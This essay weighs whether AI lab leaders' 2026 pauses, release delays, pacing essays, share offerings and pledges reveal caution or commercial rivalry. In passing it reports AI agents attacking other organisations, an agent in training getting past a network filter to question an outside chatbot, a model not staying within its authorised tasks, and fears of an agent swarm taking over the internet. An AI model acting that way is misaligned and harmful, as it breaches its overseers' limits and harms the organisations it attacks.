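By the yardstick, the two-week pause in August cost OpenAI and its investors about $0.4 billion. But the company had just learned that its agents had attacked another firm, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and hostile laws. The pause can't have delayed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for long, because the release began on 3 September. A company that cared only about profit would probably have stopped for two weeks too, so the pause fits all four accounts.

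The September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. In November, NDTV Profit reported, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is OpenAI's own estimate, but the pace of Google's releases makes it believable. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned blog post.

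Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do. Each month of waiting would cost about $0.8 billion by the yardstick. But businesses don't want software that does things they haven't approved, so shelving the model may simply have been a good business decision.

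Still, software companies often ship a flawed product and repair it later, and a leader who cared above all about staying ahead would have been tempted to do the same when Google was about to launch. If we put the chance of shelving the model at 80% for a leader following OpenAI's stated plan and 50% for one who mainly wants to win, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which is modest evidence against rivalry as Altman's only motive. Shelving the model isn't evidence against a hidden plan, since a leader with one would also want to avoid a scandal.

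### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic gave up less with its halts in August. The company had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. Anthropic lost some research time but little revenue, because customers don't buy tests. Any company whose tests had attacked other organisations would have stopped them, whatever its chief executive wanted.

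Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it withheld Mythos, a model it called too dangerous for the public. It did so from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a personal blog hostile to Anthropic. In October, Amodei wrote on X that withholding the model had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By the yardstick, the four-month delay cost about $3.3 billion.

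Anthropic was also protecting itself from possible lawsuits by victims of a dangerous model, and the warning brought publicity. But its decision to wait came months before the summer's accidents became public. A leader who mainly feared being overtaken would have been reluctant to do so. This decision is the best evidence from 2026 that Amodei will give up some of his lead for caution, though the size of the lost lead is his own guess.

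### What Amodei's September essay asked for

On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

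Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
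2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two would also slow its rivals, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a slowdown might help Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It had also just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares.

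But a sincere leader would propose the same steps. In the earlier example of two companies that distrust each other, each leader wants to slow down, but only if the other does too. So we can't tell from the essay whether Amodei fears AI or likes being first.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that careful companies can build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on what other people do, so the other two would still be reasons for him to go on if every other laboratory stopped.

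Hassabis has said that he thinks he would support a pause if everyone joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would too. Amodei's reasons suggest that he might not. Not supporting a pause even if everyone joined would fit his history, since he came to AI to speed up medicine, and would also fit enjoyment of the work. It would fit poorly with the idea that he builds only because others will.

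Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't explain how he would learn this, as thezvi points out.

### How the other leaders replied

Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing, which had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

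Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg, however, implied on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

The others gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Alberto writes that President Trump soon rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's government dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". A leader who expected those responses could safely support a plan that needed both governments' support. Tech Trenches had described Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

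Agreement also pleased the staff. In July, Axios reported, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a petition asking Washington to create a means of slowing AI down, and Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Altman needed to keep his researchers, so he had good reason to sound as though he was listening to them.

Zuckerberg's reply is slightly better evidence of his motives, because he passed up some easy goodwill by giving it. It is consistent with his published plan to spread AI widely. But Meta trails the leaders, and a freeze would have kept it there, so he would have given the same reply if he only wanted to catch up.

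### What the companies have done since

The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest to check. METR, the nonprofit Amodei had suggested, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but says Anthropic and OpenAI are giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

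Anthropic has trade secrets worth protecting, so the redactions don't prove that it is hiding bad news. But they mean that it gives up less by being open than the September essay implied, so its openness is weaker evidence of care.

Anthropic then gave up at least six weeks by delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

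The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up some of the lost time.

The security work serves Anthropic directly, because the weights of its best model are probably its most valuable asset and a thief who copied them could compete with it. A purely commercial company might well have spent six weeks improving its security. The time spent on alignment is harder to explain commercially, but outsiders don't know how much of the delay it took up.

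Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. That is true, but the best reason to believe the delay is real, also given in the blog, is that Anthropic had mentioned it on 26 October among the risks in its share-offering documents, where a false statement would carry legal penalties.

Those documents also weaken the blog's claim that investors saw no harm in the six-week delay. The blog bases this claim on a rise of about 7% in Anthropic's shares on the morning of Amodei's essay. But investors had known about the delay for a month, so the rise can't show what they thought of it. An index provider was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy.

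Two other measures accompanied the delay. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

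Amodei accepts a wait of two weeks on his own, but as Parekh notes, he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which his rivals would have to observe too. The difference is a rough measure of how much he will give up by himself. Someone following Anthropic's stated plan would behave this way, because the plan depends on staying near the front, but so would a rival who wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible.

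OpenAI published its essay on limiting superintelligence the same day, without setting a numerical limit, a timetable or an enforcer. Altman admitted that supporting limits was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", NDTV Profit reported. Because he committed to nothing specific, his reluctance adds less weight to the statement than it normally would.

Google's conduct has not matched Hassabis's words. With its four launches that autumn, the company seems to have used its rivals' caution to catch up. But Hassabis had already handed the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu, so the launches are better evidence about Google than about him. We would expect such launches if competition matters more than a leader's character.

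### Whether the theories explain the spending on chips

Cowen proposed testing each of these accounts by whether it explains what the leaders spend on compute. Talk of a slowdown has barely affected that spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Alphabet later raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Musk's xAI raised $20 billion for infrastructure and AI development, Outlook India reported, and Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News.

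Rivalry easily passes this test, since no leader wants their company to be short of chips. A plan to gain lasting power also passes, as do the published plans of Anthropic and OpenAI, which require both companies to stay at the frontier.

Enjoyment of building is a weaker explanation for spending on data centres. It explains why a leader would want chips to train a better model, but much of a data centre's capacity serves customers. Few engineers would raise tens of billions of dollars because they enjoy serving customers, though they might do it to pay for the research they like.

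The only theory that clearly fails is that the leaders asked for a slowdown in order to spend less.

The test also doesn't show whether the companies intend to slow down. They order chips long in advance and also need them to serve customers, so total spending could keep rising during a real slowdown. A more useful measure would be how each company divides its compute among training stronger models, safety research and paying customers. If the share for training fell while the share for safety research rose, that would be much stronger evidence for what Amodei and Altman have said than an essay is.

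### Selling shares during a slowdown

Amodei asked for a slower pace while preparing the largest share offering in history, and critics thought the two were connected. According to SBS, they argued that spending less on training would let OpenAI and Anthropic show investors more attractive accounts before listing.

Anthropic's dates don't fit this explanation well. Its offering documents came out on 26 October, and the delayed training run would have started in November, so the delay can't have improved the accounts that investors read before the listing. It could make the company's first results as a listed firm look better by moving some costs into January, but it would save little if Anthropic pays for the chips whether or not it trains on them.

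Critics also called it contradictory to warn of danger and then sell shares as planned. Anthropic answered that a listed company has to be more transparent, according to an Axios report cited by SBS. This has proved true in one respect, since Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its offering documents a month before Amodei wrote about it. However, Anthropic also warned in those documents that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue, which new shareholders may complain about.

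Altman did the opposite and postponed OpenAI's listing to 2027, saying that safety came first. But the New York Times had reported in June, according to SBS, that OpenAI was already considering a delay because investors seemed unlikely to value it at the trillion dollars it hoped for. By the end of September, Bloomberg reported, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI could evidently afford to wait for the large sum a listing would bring, so the postponement is almost no evidence that Altman puts safety before money.

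Tech Trenches finds that every warning in 2026 came close to a launch or a financing event. By the blog's own dates, Anthropic launched a model on 22 September, published its offering documents on 26 October, launched two more models on 9 November and listed on 19 November. Of the 80 days from Amodei's first essay to his second, 69 fall within 11 days of one of those events. A warning published on a random day in that period would therefore have had about an 86% chance of appearing to be timed, so the overlap adds little to the suspicion that Amodei timed his.

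### Fortunes and control

Some leaders have promised to give away much of their fortunes. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. Altman and Musk have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate at least half of their wealth. Zuckerberg and his wife promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares through an organisation they control.

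Anthropic's founders have only pledged this money, and they can still change their minds. Even if they give all they promised, most of them will hardly notice the loss, since a founder with a $10 billion stake who gives away 80% keeps $2 billion. The pledges do make it less likely that Amodei and his co-founders build AI to get rich. In this respect they look better than Brockman, whose journal shows that he once cared about getting rich. But like other sacrifices of money, the pledges can't help us choose between the four accounts.

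Whether leaders give up control distinguishes the accounts better than whether they give up money, and they have given up much less control. Zuckerberg let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases but kept his majority of the votes. Amodei's co-founders or a trust still control Anthropic's key decisions, and METR can report on the company but cannot stop it. Hassabis gave up the most control when he stopped running Google DeepMind, though he may have done so because he preferred to return to research.

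Amodei has offered to give the government some control. The law he described in November would let a regulator block a dangerous model. But the bill Anthropic had been showing Congress a few weeks earlier was milder, according to a Politico report cited by Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, while Amodei's essay says states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

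The leaked draft bill deserves more weight than the essay because Anthropic didn't write the bill for the public, but one draft is not enough to establish a hidden aim. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic asked for less in private than in public, as the regulatory-capture version of the hidden plan predicts. But lobbyists often start with a bill they think can pass, and two days after the Politico report, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise the part about state laws.

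### People who left

Some employees have given up or risked far more money for their beliefs, in proportion to what they had, than any of the six leaders. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company later dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Coxon left Anthropic in September before he had earned his shares. Losses like these matter to an ordinary researcher, and neither man gained a company or a better job by leaving. They might have wanted attention, though they could have got it at less expense.

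Sutskever's motives for leaving OpenAI are harder to infer. He left in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman, and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion within a year. He gave up a senior position but gained a laboratory of his own. He might have left because he was worried about safety at OpenAI, because he wanted to do research without a consumer business around him, or because he wanted to be in charge. Amodei's motives for leaving OpenAI in 2020 are similarly unclear.

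The leaders may be as sincere as Kokotajlo and Coxon. Umoh describes their choice with the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". People who think an institution is going wrong can leave and speak freely, or stay and try to change it from within. A researcher who leaves gives up little influence, but a chief executive gives up nearly all of his, so he could share Coxon's fears completely and still think he should stay. But the longer he stays, the harder it becomes to tell principled dissent from an attempt to excuse himself afterwards, as Umoh says of insiders in general.

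### Choices that would tell more

Amodei's "race to the top" strategy makes his sacrifices hard to interpret. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, good conduct helps Anthropic recruit better researchers, and sometimes brings it customers and favourable coverage too. The better the strategy works, the less Anthropic gives up by behaving well, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of Amodei's motives.

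To reveal more about a leader's motives, a choice would have to hurt the company even after counting such benefits. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI were clearly ahead, with a model that behaved well and that customers wanted, and stopped training stronger models for a year while its rivals carried on. Neither rivalry nor greed would explain that, and someone who loved building would find it miserable. However, none of the published plans requires a company to stop alone when it could safely continue. A leader who refused to stop might be following his plan faithfully, so refusing would reveal much less about his motives than stopping would.

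Smaller choices would be fairer tests of what leaders will give up. Anthropic could wait 60 days instead of 14 before using a new model to improve the next one, even if no law required it. Altman could define his limit on superintelligence with a number and let someone outside OpenAI decide when a model had reached it. Any of the companies could let its evaluators publish without its approval, or give them the power to stop a training run. Hassabis could publicly oppose a Gemini launch that his own standards would delay. Musk could refuse to rent chips to a lab he considered reckless, and Zuckerberg could bind himself to obey Meta's board if it voted to withhold a model.
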